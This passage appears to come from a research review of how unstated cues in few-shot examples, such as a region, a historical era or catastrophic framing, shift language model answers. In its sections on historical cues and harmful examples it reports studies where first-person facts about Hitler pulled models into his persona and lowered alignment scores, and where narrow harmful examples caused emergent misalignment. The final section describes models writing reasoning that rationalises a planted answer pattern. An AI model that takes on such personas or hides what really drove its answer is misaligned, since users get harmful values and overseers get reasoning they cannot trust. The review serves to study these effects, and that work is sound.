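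Naming a region outright sometimes pushed models away from stereotyped answers. In contexts where the text settled the answer, Mistral-7B scored −0.64, which means it often contradicted the text to avoid a stereotype. When cues replaced the names, regional scores in these contexts stayed between 0.01 and 0.07. Training against stereotypes seems to have made these models more careful about groups' names than about their customs.

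Vedula and colleagues also tried few-shot prompts with five examples. The overall bias of the open models fell from 0.31 to 0.06, and regional bias fell from 0.15 to 0.01. "Unknown" answers rose to 89%, so the examples probably taught the models that "Unknown" was an acceptable answer. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the examples, because the prompts may also have included instructions to be fair, which alone reduced overall bias to 0.13. The paper's description of the method includes these instructions, but the printed prompt does not.

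The cultural cues in *ImplicitBBQ* are in the questions, not in the examples. Vedula and colleagues used the examples as a remedy and did not vary the culture they came from. The paper is evidence that models respond to unlabelled customs, but it does not show that customs in solved examples carry over to a question about something else.

### Examples from one country

*Self-Alignment* (Choenni and Shutova, 2024) comes closer to that. It used 237 statements based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. Each had a gap and two possible answers, such as "I have _ confidence in the government". Choenni and Shutova had a model complete each statement ten times, then repeated the test with five other statements in front, each filled in with the majority answer from one country. The examples they print never name the country.

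With Llama3-8B and American answers, 117 statements had at least one completion that differed from the American majority. Adding the five examples increased the number of completions that matched the majority for 73% of these statements and decreased it for 18%. For the four other models, the share of statements with an increase ranged from 51% to 70%.

Chance may account for some of this improvement. Choenni and Shutova retested only the statements that a model had failed to get right in all ten runs. Since completions vary from run to run, some of these would do better the second time anyway, and the test left out the statements that examples could only have made worse. But chance can't explain all of the improvement, because Cohere's CommandR usually got its misaligned statements wrong in nearly every run, and the examples still improved 65% of them, often correcting them completely.

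It is less clear what the model picked up from the examples. Examples that shared words with the target statement worked better than random ones. In one case the examples expressed no confidence in the press, the banks or the parliament and complete confidence in the courts and the police, and the model then answered that it had no confidence in the government. It could have reached that answer by continuing one person's opinions, without linking them to the United States. The three explanations that Choenni and Shutova print, which Llama3-8B gave afterwards, fit this reading. They refer to "the speaker", "the individual" and "the previous statements", and none mentions a country.

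The obvious check would be to keep everything in English and fill in the examples with, say, Pakistani answers. Choenni and Shutova tested 13 other countries, but always in a language of that country, so the language may have contributed to the results. *Reasoning Shapes Alignment* (2025) also puts survey examples in prompts, but its instructions assign the model the cultural background of a named country. Balasubramanian and colleagues test a contrast between Asian and American content. Not every regional theme works, as German cities and Israeli dishes have failed as cues inside a prompt.

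There is better evidence that the choice of examples can change how a model treats social groups. Guo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Amplifier*, had models label the emotion in sentences about people whose first names or pronouns indicated race or gender. They drew the examples at random many times over and measured bias as

| P(correct | group 1) − P(correct | group 2) |,

along with two related measures that look at each emotion separately. Compared with prompts without examples, the largest bias among the draws rose for a number of models, while the average bias often did not. In an extreme case, OPT-6.7B with examples recognised sadness in 88% of the sad sentences about women and 42% of those about men. Without examples, the figures were 52% and 68%.

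The average offers little reassurance to a programmer, who picks one set of examples and keeps it. Still, Guo and colleagues tested mostly old models, such as OPT, GPT-J and Llama 2, and region was not among the groups. They also did not isolate which shared feature of an unlucky set of examples caused the harm.

### Recognising a region without using it

Miao and colleagues used the conversations about the thermometer to test separately whether a model could identify the user's country and whether it used the right units when the user asked about a picture. A single cue, such as the name of a shop, raised the share of correct country guesses from almost zero to around 80%, and two cues made the guesses nearly perfect. The models' choice of units improved much more slowly, even though the prompt had asked for answers that suited the user's culture.

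The gap mostly closed when Miao and colleagues told the models to work out the user's background before answering, which fits what Padmanabhan and colleagues found about reasoning in words.

A cue can also change a model's answer without the model identifying the group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) rewrote requests for advice in African American Vernacular English. The model OLMo-2 never identified these users as Black, but the dialect changed its advice more than it changed the advice of the other two models. Asking a model where a prompt seems to come from is therefore a poor test of whether the place affected its answer, because the model can identify the place without using it, or respond to the wording without connecting it to any group.

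### Whether one cue can stand for a culture

Tonneau and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether different cues for the same group have the same effect. Across 14.8 million prompts, they signalled race and gender in the United States through first names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label, and asked for advice on health, salaries and the law. For each cue, they measured how far each answer shifted from the answer given without a cue, then correlated these shifts. The average correlation was only 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same racial group, compared with 0.98 between Black and White users when the kind of cue was the same.

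The kind of cue seems to matter more than the group, but the second figure is probably inflated. A name cue adds a line about the user to the prompt, and a history cue adds a whole conversation. Both groups' prompts get the same kind of addition and the baseline gets none, so any effect of the extra text makes the groups look alike. A baseline with an equally long but uninformative addition would have been fairer.

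The results on the direction of bias don't have this problem, because they compare the two groups directly. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues led to clearly opposite conclusions about which racial group fared better. A study using a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues 32.4% of the time. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) found less disagreement between cues, using six cues and seven models. Their cues correlated highly overall, but still differed enough to change conclusions about bias.

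Neither study tested countries, but the same concern applies to them. A prompt that mentions the Ganges, the Taj Mahal and Bombay signals India through famous places. Another prompt could signal it through sums in which Priya and Arjun split a bill in rupees. If only the first prompt made "cricket" more likely, it would be a mistake to attribute the effect to Indian culture rather than to famous places. To support a claim about a culture, a study needs to test several cues that have little in common except the culture, and report a separate result for each.

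### A question about table manners

Suppose the last line of the India prompt were "Is it rude to eat with your fingers?" Unlike the question about sport, this one has no worldwide answer. In much of India people eat many dishes with the right hand, while at an American dinner it would be odd to eat most food that way. After three Indian lines, "No, but use your right hand" may be the answer the asker needs.

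Without examples, a model's answer can already favor some countries' customs, so treating it as neutral would make things worse. Arif and colleagues collected 9,261 everyday situations with a documented local custom, such as the Indonesian one of setting a wrapped present aside to open later. When the prompt named no country, advice from the three models they tested fitted the custom in 40% to 52% of cases, and the rate was 22 to 26 points higher for the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand than for the other countries. Naming the country raised the overall rates by 14.5 to 22.8 points. A regional cue that works the same way would replace an unstated American assumption with an unstated Indian one, which is an improvement for some users.

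Models follow statements about a culture in a prompt even when they are false. When Arif and colleagues named the country but misstated its custom, only 16% to 43% of the advice fitted the real custom, less than without any such information. Blocking the false statement inside the models restored the right answer in most cases, so the models often had the correct information. The false statements were about the same situation as the question, so a wrong answer in a solved example might do less harm. Still, developers risk misleading the model when they write examples about a culture they don't know well.

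The programmer's app has users everywhere, so "It depends where you are" would be a better answer than one for India or the United States alone. If the app does give an answer for India, beginning it with "In India" is better than saying only "No, it's perfectly polite", because a user in Boston can then see that the answer may not apply to her dinner.

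## Historical cues

A historical cue signals an era through the vocabulary, prices, technology or events in the examples, without giving a date. Here is an invented prompt that contains one:

```
What lights the streets at night? Gas.
What pulls a cab? A horse.
How does urgent news get from London to New York? By the Atlantic cable.
What causes malaria?
```

A Londoner of the 1870s could have written the first three lines, and would probably have answered the fourth with "bad air from marshes". The modern answer is a parasite that mosquitoes carry. A proofreader would flag this prompt, unlike the India prompt, because its answers are out of date, which makes it a stronger hint that the asker wants old answers. If the questions were in the past tense ("What used to light the streets at night?"), the answers would be true, but the prompt would look like a modern history quiz, whose author would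 expect the parasite. Both versions mention the same gas lamps and horses, so a model that gave the old answer only to the present-tense version would be doing more than associating old things with old answers.

An era can affect the style of an answer, the knowledge in it or the values behind it. Period style concerns wording. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models represent the past, compares two explanations of what makes the blood flow. A medical textbook of 1888 gives "the ventricular stroke" as the "real cause", while a present-day model calls the heart's contraction and relaxation the "primary driver", a phrase that was rare before 1960. Period knowledge is what people of the time believed to be true, as in the question about malaria. Period values are what they thought right or proper. For example, many middle-class Londoners of the 1870s would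 have said that a married woman should not go out to work.

These effects need not occur together, because a model can report one current year while its verb tenses imply another. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked models for the year. To find which years a model treated as past, they also checked whether it continued prompts like "In 1960 there" with "was" or with "is" or "will". They then stated a different current year in the prompt. A small model they had trained to use such statements reported the new year correctly for 94.6% of 351 target years, but its verb tenses matched that year for only 1.7%. The best of the other models they tested scored 53.3% on tense.

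### Facts about an unnamed man

In February 2026 Berczi, Kim and colleagues published a blog post, *In-Context Learning Alone Can Induce Weird Generalization*, about narrow examples that change a model's answers on unrelated subjects. Their examples were questions and answers about the life of Adolf Hitler, written in the first person and never naming him. Each was true and harmless by itself. In one, the answer to "Where were you born?" is Austria, near the German border. Others concern his favourite music and daily habits.

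Berczi and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prompts with varying numbers of these facts before a question. They tested identity with five questions about the model's name, town of birth, parents' names and year of birth. They asked each question 20 times in separate conversations, which gave 100 answers for each number of facts. Another model judged whether the answers matched Hitler.

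On Llama, the share of matching answers rose along an S-shaped curve that the formula of Bigelow and colleagues fits well. The share passed 50% at about six facts and was close to 100% by 15. GPT-4.1's curve was similar but levelled off at around 90%. Qwen3-Next 80B needed more facts than Llama, and GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant.

The facts also changed answers to questions unrelated to biography. The judge scored answers to five such questions, including what the model would do as ruler of the world. Scores ran from 0 to 100 and measured alignment, or roughly how well the answers fit the values expected of an assistant. Llama's score fell from about 92 to about 53 according to the post's summary, though the post's detailed results give 20 to 30 with 32 facts. GPT-4.1's score fell only to between 70 and 80. On a broader set of 38 questions, Llama's score fell from about 91 to 74. Examples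 with no political or moral content therefore changed the values a model expressed, although these were one man's values and not those of his era in general.

A further test bears on whether the model was using inference or association. Half of the examples were facts about Hitler in tags, and half were ordinary assistant answers without tags, such as "As an AI, I don't have a birthplace". When the question also had tags, nearly all the answers matched Hitler. When it didn't, the answers were closer to the model's usual ones. Swapping the tags between the two sets of examples reversed the pattern. The words in the prompt were almost the same each time, so the presence of facts about Hitler can't by itself explain the difference. The model may still have been doing something simple, such as copying from the examples that looked most like the question.

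Berczi and colleagues then used facts about three American presidents, Washington, Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt. These produced era-specific answers, and with 32 examples, 40% to 60% of the responses related to the president. This is the closest the experiment comes to a successful historical cue, but the figure does not distinguish answers specific to the president from answers typical of his era. For example, a model that mentions the telegraph may be answering as Lincoln or as anyone from the 1860s.

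### Ninety examples with no effect

The same method failed on three other sets of examples: German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names. Berczi and colleagues put up to 90 examples from each set in a prompt, nearly three times as many as it took with the presidents, and found essentially no shift in persona. The bird names matter most here because old vocabulary with no date or famous person is exactly what a historical cue is supposed to be. According to Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, the names are archaic, and earlier researchers had found that training a model on them, rather than putting them in a prompt, made it act like someone living in the 1800s.

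Some invented odds illustrate how weak this makes each bird name as evidence. If the odds against the Hitler persona start at a million to one, and six equally weighted facts bring them to even, each fact multiplies the odds in its favor by ten. If a nineteenth-century persona starts from the same odds, and 90 equally weighted bird names don't bring them to even, each name multiplies the odds in its favor by less than 1.17. A nineteenth-century speaker should also be likelier at the outset than one particular man, which would make each name even weaker evidence.

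Berczi and colleagues explain the contrast by proposing that a model shifts persona only if all the examples fit one coherent figure who is well represented in its training text. Facts about Hitler's childhood, music and habits fit one much-described man, whereas cities, dishes and birds point to no particular person, so a model can treat them as ordinary lists. The contrast fits the Bayesian picture, but it could have other explanations. The successful sets use "you" and "I", which can lead a model to take on an identity in a way that a list of facts about the world does not. Also, the study measured shifts in persona, so it could have missed a smaller effect on a single answer.

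Two new sets of examples would help distinguish these explanations. In one, an unknown clerk of the 1870s would describe his lamp, his wages and his journey to work in the first person. The other would give facts about Charles Darwin in the third person. The Darwin set should work better if fame and coherence matter, and the clerk set should work better if the first person matters.

Sturgeon and colleagues have carried out part of such a test. They used the same kind of first-person facts on Llama 3.3 70B for ten historical figures, from Herodotus to Richard Nixon, and five generic types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. The average share of answers in character rose much more slowly than it had for Hitler:

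| Facts in the prompt | Answers in character |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3% |
| 6 | 10.4% |
| 10 | 25.1% |
| 20 | 46.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% |

Scores varied widely around the average. The more famous characters reached 80% to 100%, while the more obscure ones stayed at 0%. This supports the part of the explanation about being well represented, and it means the six-fact midpoint holds for an exceptionally famous man. One of the five identity questions asked about the character's era, so the zeros also suggest that the sets for obscure characters did not even convey a period. By contrast, a prompt that openly described the character succeeded every time.

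By contrast, one result from Sturgeon and colleagues suggests that a model may pick up a general sense of the past from facts that don't describe a single coherent person. They trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones by a model's internal activity, and compared falsehoods the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an aether, with falsehoods the character would have rejected. In Llama, 32 facts about one character shifted the probe's scores in favour of the believed falsehoods by 0.88. A mix of facts about the 14 other characters, who span some 2,400 years, shifted them by 0.67, while unrelated encyclopedia facts shifted them by about 0.35. However, the mixed facts had no such effect in the smaller Qwen 3 8B, and a shift inside a model need not change its answers.

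### When the prompt gives the date

Most research on language models and the past states the period outright, so its results can only suggest a rough upper limit on the effect of a cue that leaves the period unstated. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) gives some direct support for this reading. It tested two ways of setting a date and reports that "Assume today is May 1, 2009" let through more knowledge from after that date than an explicit ban on using such knowledge. A few lines about gas lamps indicate the period less explicitly than either instruction.

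*Chronologic* contains 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. Some ask a model to fill a gap in a passage, some test knowledge or inference, and others ask for a short passage or a line of dialogue that would suit the time. A frame before each question describes the source. One question asks how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as an Indian nationalist historian would have answered in 1922. That historian credited Indians, whereas a British colonial report of 1882 credited Macaulay.

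Underwood and colleagues tested models ranging from Talkie-1930, which learned only from text written before 1931, to GPT-6 Astra. Judges from Anthropic's Claude family scored the answers. The best score for writing passages and dialogue was 71.7, from GPT-5.6, on a scale where genuine historical passages average 90. For one model, GPT-5.4, they also shuffled the frames, so that the question stayed the same but the details of its source were wrong:

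| Task | Right frame | Wrong frame | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps | 89.9 | 83.7 | 6.2 |
| Writing passages and dialogue | 68.0 | 54.3 | 13.7 |
| Knowledge and inference | 93.1 | 85.9 | 7.2 |

These drops are modest for a frame that explicitly gives the model wrong information. But the shuffled frames all came from the same hundred years and changed the country, genre and author as well as the date, so the drops can't be attributed to era alone. The questions also often contained old prose, which would have helped the model infer the right period. A frame from the wrong millennium might cause a much larger drop.

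Models have changed most in style. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens gave GPT-4o passages from books of 1905 to 1914, told it the year, and asked it to continue in the same style. A separate model that estimates when a text was written placed most of GPT-4o's prose in the twenty-first century. On a measure where 0 means the estimated dates have the same distribution as those of real period prose, GPT-4o scored 0.310 after one example and 0.350 after 20, so extra examples did not help. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.002 after training on about two thousand period passages.

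*Chronologic* has since shown that a stated date is enough for newer models. On average, GPT-4o's answers sounded 79 years too modern, GPT-4.1's 27.5 years and GPT-6 Astra's only 4. Recent models tend to exaggerate the period, though, using "thee" and "thou" in Victorian dialogue where they don't belong and making women too pious. It is unclear whether period prose alone would now have this effect. No published study seems to have repeated the 2025 experiment on a recent model with the date removed.

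Telling a model to answer as if its knowledge ended at an earlier date works well on direct questions but badly on indirect ones. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested such prompts on three models. The models switched to the older answer on about 82.5% of direct factual questions, such as who the American president is, but on about 19% of questions that a later event affects only indirectly. For example, a model given a 2018 cutoff should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them until 2021 had not yet happened. Models that reason in words before answering did much better on these indirect questions, and DeepSeek-R1 switched on 70% to 72% of them.

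Naming a date barely helps language models predict people's values, at least over recent decades. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to predict how people in 72 countries answered survey questions in different years between 1985 and 2022. Attitudes can change quickly. In France, the share who agreed that people worry too much about the environment and too little about prices and jobs fell from 46.5% in 2010 to 17.4% in 2020. Naming the year improved between 20% and 44% of the predictions, depending on the model, and worsened about as many. But it helped all six models with older surveys where attitudes had since changed very strongly, so a date may bring out the values of the 1870s more easily than those of 1999.

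Saha and colleagues also found that predictions made without a specified year were closest to the most recent survey in only 46% to 48% of cases. A model's default answers about values are often somewhat out of date, so an old-fashioned answer isn't necessarily caused by the examples in the prompt.

### How strong an era signal must be

The number of examples needed depends on what has to change. Llama needed about six facts about a very famous man to take on his whole persona, and even 32 were not enough for obscure figures. A few examples that merely come from an old almanac are therefore unlikely to give a programmer's app a Victorian persona.

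Changing a single answer can take much less, depending on how likely the old answer already was. Suppose that each example triples the odds of the old answer. If a model starts out giving "bad air" a probability of 0.1%, three examples raise it to under 3%, and it takes seven to pass 50%. If the question is instead what a guest should bring to dinner, and the model starts out giving an old-fashioned answer a probability of 20%, the same three examples raise it to 87%. These numbers are invented, but by this reasoning a weak historical cue should affect wording and matters of taste well before it affects settled facts. The graded set of Balasubramanian and colleagues includes an era cue that targets single answers, which is a fairer test of a weak signal than asking a model for its mother's name.

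## Framing cues such as an emphasis on catastrophe

A framing cue can slant the example answers towards disaster, loss or danger while everything in them stays correct. Here is one example answer in two versions, both invented for illustration:

```
Question: Why do bridges have expansion joints?

Neutral: Steel and concrete expand in hot weather, and the joints
give them room. Without the joints, the deck could buckle.

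Catastrophic: Without the joints, the deck could buckle with traffic
still on it. Steel and concrete swell in every heatwave, and only the
joints give them room.
```

An engineer would accept either version. Suppose three answers in the catastrophic style, including the one about a buckling bridge, come before the question "What happens when one of a lift's cables snaps?" For most lifts, the right answer is that the other cables hold, and that brakes would grip the rails if they didn't. After those examples, a model may be more likely to answer that the lift plunges down the shaft. The examples contain no evidence about lifts, so their emphasis on catastrophe is a cue.

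Someone who writes three Indian examples may reasonably want an Indian answer, and someone who writes three alarming examples, such as a safety instructor, may reasonably want an alarming style. But hardly anyone who writes alarming examples wants a false statement about lifts. If the slant changes the facts in the answer, and not just their order or wording, the answer is wrong whoever is asking. This makes framing cues easier to judge than regional ones, at least for factual questions.

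*Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models* (Asghari and Nenno, 2025) quotes Robert Entman's definition of framing from communication research: "selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient". The bridge example also involves selection. The traffic is a realistic detail, but only the catastrophic version mentions it.

### Wording, mood and wrong content

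Researchers also use "framing" in another sense, which goes back to a 1981 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the certain option, but when Tversky and Kahneman described it as 400 people dying, most chose the gamble. Their experiment changed the wording of the choice itself, whereas a framing cue slants only the solved questions before the target question.

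Emotional tone also differs from an emphasis on catastrophe, because it expresses someone's feelings. "I'm terrified of getting this wrong" has an emotional tone even if the question is about lost keys, while a report that a bridge collapsed and killed 40 people can emphasize catastrophe without expressing any emotion.

Examples can also contain wrong or harmful content. If an example answer advises a bridge inspector to skip the joints, a model that then gives bad advice may be copying the recommendation, regardless of the answer's style. Most of the evidence on slant comes from studies that changed the mood or content of a prompt, often both, so it applies only indirectly to framing cues.

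### Frightening passages before other questions

Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 first-person accounts of traumatic events, each about 300 words long. After each account, the model rated statements such as "I am tense" from a questionnaire that measures anxiety in people. Total scores range from 20 to 80. GPT-4 averaged 30.8 without an account and 67.8 with one. Scores ranged from 61.6 after an account of a road accident to 77.2 after a military story. Adding a relaxation exercise after the account lowered the average to 44.4.

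The effect is large, but the questionnaire is related to the story that precedes it. Right after a first-person story about an ambush, "I am tense" is almost a question about the story, and a model could answer it by continuing in the narrator's voice. Ben-Zion and colleagues did not test any other task. They use "anxiety" only as a metaphor for the model's answers.

In an earlier study, *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) asked two GPT models to write passages of about 100 words about things that made them anxious, and neutral passages about facts they knew, such as the invention of the chocolate chip cookie. They then put these passages before questions about social groups that, like the ambiguous questions in *ImplicitBBQ*, can't be answered from the text. One question asks whether a grandson or his grandfather was not comfortable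 using the phone.

Across six models, neutral passages increased bias about as much as anxious ones. Compared with no passage, an anxious one multiplied the odds of a biased answer by about 1.9 and a neutral one by about 2.0. These estimates hold constant the score that each passage produced on an anxiety questionnaire. Higher scores went with somewhat more bias, so there is some sign that fear matters in addition to the effect of having any passage at all. But the pattern did not appear in GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude-1, the two least biased models. GPT-4 had seen the test questions in training, and Coda-Forno and colleagues suspected the same of Claude-1.

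The bias measure is a bigger problem here. An answer counted as biased if it named either person, so "the grandson" counted as much as "the grandfather". This measures how readily a model guesses, and a frightening passage could make the model guess more often without making its guesses more prejudiced or gloomier.

More recent work has found weaker effects from emotion alone. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put one short emotional sentence before otherwise unchanged questions from six standard tests. One sentence expressing fear was "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" On school mathematics problems, sentences expressing fear changed the accuracy of four models by between −1.3 and +0.1 percentage points. Results varied most on a test of social reasoning, where the same emotion could help one model and hurt another. On medical exam questions,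 changing "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid" made little further difference.

Small changes in accuracy can hide larger changes in answers, as they did when Cheng and colleagues put unrelated facts before questions. Zhao and colleagues trained a small program to pick an emotion for each question, and its choices improved accuracy more reliably than adding the same emotion to every question. This hints that emotional sentences, too, change individual answers more than overall accuracy shows.

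A 2026 medical study, *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, comes closer to an emphasis on catastrophe because it varied the danger patients feared. The patients had an aneurysm, a bulge in a brain artery, that had not burst. Some feared that it would burst, and others feared the treatment. Google's Gemini 3 Pro opened with its recommendation in 4.5% of its responses to patients who feared a rupture and 30% of its responses to those who feared treatment. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cited medical guidelines in 56% of its responses to the first group and 38% of its responses to the second. Recent models therefore adjust how they answer to the danger emphasized in a prompt. But these patients stated their fear openly and it concerned the decision being made, so a good doctor would have responded to it too.

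### Slant without alarming words

A programmer who wanted neutral examples might delete words like "devastating" and still leave the examples slanted, because some words that are neutral in themselves usually appear near positive or negative ones. Linguists call this semantic prosody. "Cause" tends to come before words like "damage" and "illness", and "restore" before words like "peace" and "health".

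Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models pick up these associations. They listed pleasant and unpleasant words, such as "sunshine" and "nightmares", and asked a model to write one of two neutral words, such as "restore" or "cause", next to each. The score was

score = *p* + *n* − 1,

where *p* is the share of pleasant words that the model paired with the word that keeps good company, and *n* is the share of unpleasant words that it paired with the other. Random pairing would average 0, and a perfect association would score 1. The models scored clearly above 0 overall. When Apsel and Jones asked them directly how pleasant the neutral words were, the two groups did not differ significantly, though with only eight words the test could easily have missed a difference.

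Reasoning before answering did not reduce the effect. The average score was slightly higher with reasoning, but the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.31). On stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, by contrast, reasoning cut the average from 0.49 to 0.30, and for Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.59 to 0.18. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings in values from the models' training, which discourages stereotypes but not the use of the word "cause".

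A simpler reason to expect no reduction is that "cause nightmares" is ordinary English and "restore nightmares" is not, so there is no error for a model to correct by reasoning carefully about the pairing. In the lift question, by contrast, a model can reason its way to the other cables. The experiment also put the neutral words in the task itself, so it can't show whether "cause" in a solved example would influence a later answer as koalas and colours do.

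Genre can slant a model's account of an event. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), Ortu, Yook and colleagues collected 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions, each with a factual account and a documented distortion of it. They asked five models about each event in 11 forms, including a museum label, a social media post and a textbook passage. Three other models then judged which account each response was closer to. The share of responses that did not side with the factual account ranged from 10.6% for Grok-3-mini to 31.6% for Mistral-7B. Responses were least factual in social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches, and most factual in fact checks, structured data records and textbook passages.

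The slant was mostly toward playing down catastrophe. Only 0.8% to 4.2% of the non-factual responses presented the false version as the truth. Far more softened the event or left out its worst part, for example by calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict". For GPT-4.1-mini, this softening made up 54.5% of the non-factual responses. Framing cues might therefore minimize catastrophe as well as emphasize it. Examples written in the style of a commemorative plaque, for instance, could make a model play down a massacre.

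However, the prompts in this study named the genre, so the models were following an instruction. The genre also changed the task in ways that have little to do with slant, since a debate calls for both sides and a 280-character social media post leaves little room for detail. A test of an unstated cue would show the model three questions about events, answered in the style of museum labels, then ask about a fourth event without mentioning museums.

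### Examples that give harmful answers

The largest effects on unrelated questions come from examples with harmful content. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) gave models from four families (Gemini, Grok, Kimi-K2 and Qwen) examples of harmful behaviour in one narrow domain, then asked them harmless questions on other topics. With 16 examples, between 1% and 24% of the answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the domain. Some misaligned answers appeared with as few as two examples.

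Larger models were typically more susceptible, and reasoning before answering did not reliably protect them. Afonin and colleagues explain the effect as a conflict between staying safe and following the context. In line with this, telling a model to put safety first reduced the rate, and telling it to put the context first increased it. If this explanation is right, the effect should not fade as models get better at following examples, unless their safety training keeps up.

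A harmful example differs from a good one in what it recommends, not only in its framing. It demonstrates a way of behaving, and few-shot prompts are meant to let a model pick up behaviour from demonstrations. The catastrophic bridge answer demonstrates no bad behaviour, because it gives sound information about joints and puts the danger first.

In one respect the facts about Hitler that Berczi and colleagues used are a closer comparison, since each was true and harmless and Llama's alignment score still fell. But unlike examples about a buckling bridge or a sinking ferry, those facts together identified one notorious man. It would be surprising if a slant in correct answers changed a model's values as much as openly harmful examples do. The slant might still change the model's estimate of a particular danger, such as a snapped lift cable, but neither experiment measured anything like that.

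### Frames inside the model

If a model represents a frame internally, researchers might detect a slant even when the answer gives no sign of it. Asghari and Nenno looked for two frames from American political debate. In the "strict father" frame, authority disciplines people, and in the "nurturing parent" frame, it cares for them. They had models write short stories in each frame and removed the words "strict" and "nurturing" from the stories. They then trained probes on Llama-3-8B's internal activity at the end of each story, in layer 17 of 32.

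A probe that used one of the 4,096 numbers in that layer distinguished strict-father stories from other stories with an F1 score of 0.81. (Missed cases and false alarms both lower this score, and 1 is perfect.) For nurturing-parent stories the score was 0.88. But each group had only about 39 stories and a fifth were held back for testing, so each score is based on roughly 16 stories. All the strict-father stories also contained the word "father", and "discipline" appeared 22 times. As Asghari and Nenno acknowledge, the probe may have detected vocabulary instead of a frame.

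A probe also can't show that a model uses what the probe detects. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *StateSwap* by changing the internal activity directly. They gave two small models, Qwen-2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B, the same multiple-choice questions with one of two instructions, to pick the correct options or to pick the incorrect ones. Each prompt ended with a new marker that had no meaning to the model. The activity at this marker looked similar under both instructions in the early layers but clearly different in the middle ones. They then put the middle-layer activity from one version of a prompt into the other.

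The swap changed answers, whereas adding the marker without a swap made almost no difference to accuracy. After the swap, accuracy rose in all eight combinations of model, test and instruction. On Chinese medical questions, for example, Qwen's accuracy rose from 77.1% to 80.3% when it picked correct options and from 74.4% to 77.5% when it picked out incorrect ones. This is puzzling because, if the swap carried the instruction across, accuracy under each instruction should have moved towards accuracy under the other. The swapped activity may work more like a second look at the question than like a change of frame.

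The two framings in this study were also explicit instructions rather than few-shot examples. One could use the same method on the lift question by recording the model's internal activity after three catastrophic examples and inserting it while the model processes a prompt with three neutral ones. If the model then became more likely to say that the lift falls, we could locate the slant inside the model as well as observe its effect on the answers.

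### The same facts told two ways

None of the studies described above varies how catastrophic the solved examples sound while keeping their content fixed. Balasubramanian and colleagues do plant an emphasis on catastrophe in their examples, and their test belongs with the other experiments on planted cues.

Keeping the content fixed is hard, as the traffic on the bridge shows. One way to check is to show each person only one version of an answer, ask them to list every fact in it, and keep only the pairs whose lists match. The versions should also be equally long, since the cookie passage shows that even neutral text can change answers.

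A third, hopeful version would also help: "Thanks to the joints, the deck stays smooth through every heatwave." The hopeful and catastrophic versions are both more vivid than the neutral one, so if both made a model more likely to send the lift down the shaft, the cause would be vivid writing rather than the emphasis on disaster.

The target questions matter just as much. They should include some where the alarming answer is wrong, as it is for the lift, and some where it is right, such as "What happens if you pour water on burning oil?", where the water turns to steam and throws flaming oil across the kitchen. A model that merely favoured alarming answers would do better on the oil question but worse on the lift question. A model that had come to reason more carefully about danger could do better on the oil question without getting the lift question wrong.

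## Showing by experiment that a cue moved the answer

A cue in the layout of a prompt is the easiest kind to plant, because a researcher can add it or take it away without changing a word of the questions. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They reordered the options in multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always "(A)", then asked a new question. According to Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, a follow-up that Turpin co-wrote, this led models to write reasoning in favour of (A) on the new question. Here is an invented prompt of the same type:

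```
Which is a fruit? (A) apple (B) hammer. Answer: (A)
Which is a metal? (A) iron (B) silk. Answer: (A)
Which is a bird? (A) robin (B) trout. Answer: (A)
Which is a planet? (A) Sirius (B) Venus. Answer:
```

A model that answers (A) may have followed the pattern, or it may not know that Sirius is a star. To find out which, the researcher swaps the two options in the final question, so that Venus comes first, and asks again. A model that believes Sirius is a planet will now answer (B), so one that answers (A) again is following the position or the letter.

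A model that answers (A) after examples whose right answer is always (A) may not have been influenced by them, because some models favor (A) whatever comes before the question. The researcher therefore also needs a version of the prompt whose examples have a mix of (A) and (B) as right answers. The pattern moved the model's answer only if the model is more likely to choose (A) after the one-sided examples than after the mixed ones.

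A cue that works on one model can fail on another, so each new model needs its own test. When Chua and colleagues tried the always-(A) examples on a later version of GPT-3.5, the effect was too small for them to use.

### Easy, medium and difficult cues

Balasubramanian and colleagues put the always-first pattern at one end of a scale with three grades:

| Grade | What the examples share | Test questions | How they compared answers |
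|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A region or culture, a historical era, or a framing such as an emphasis on catastrophe | Not named | Two separate sets of questions |
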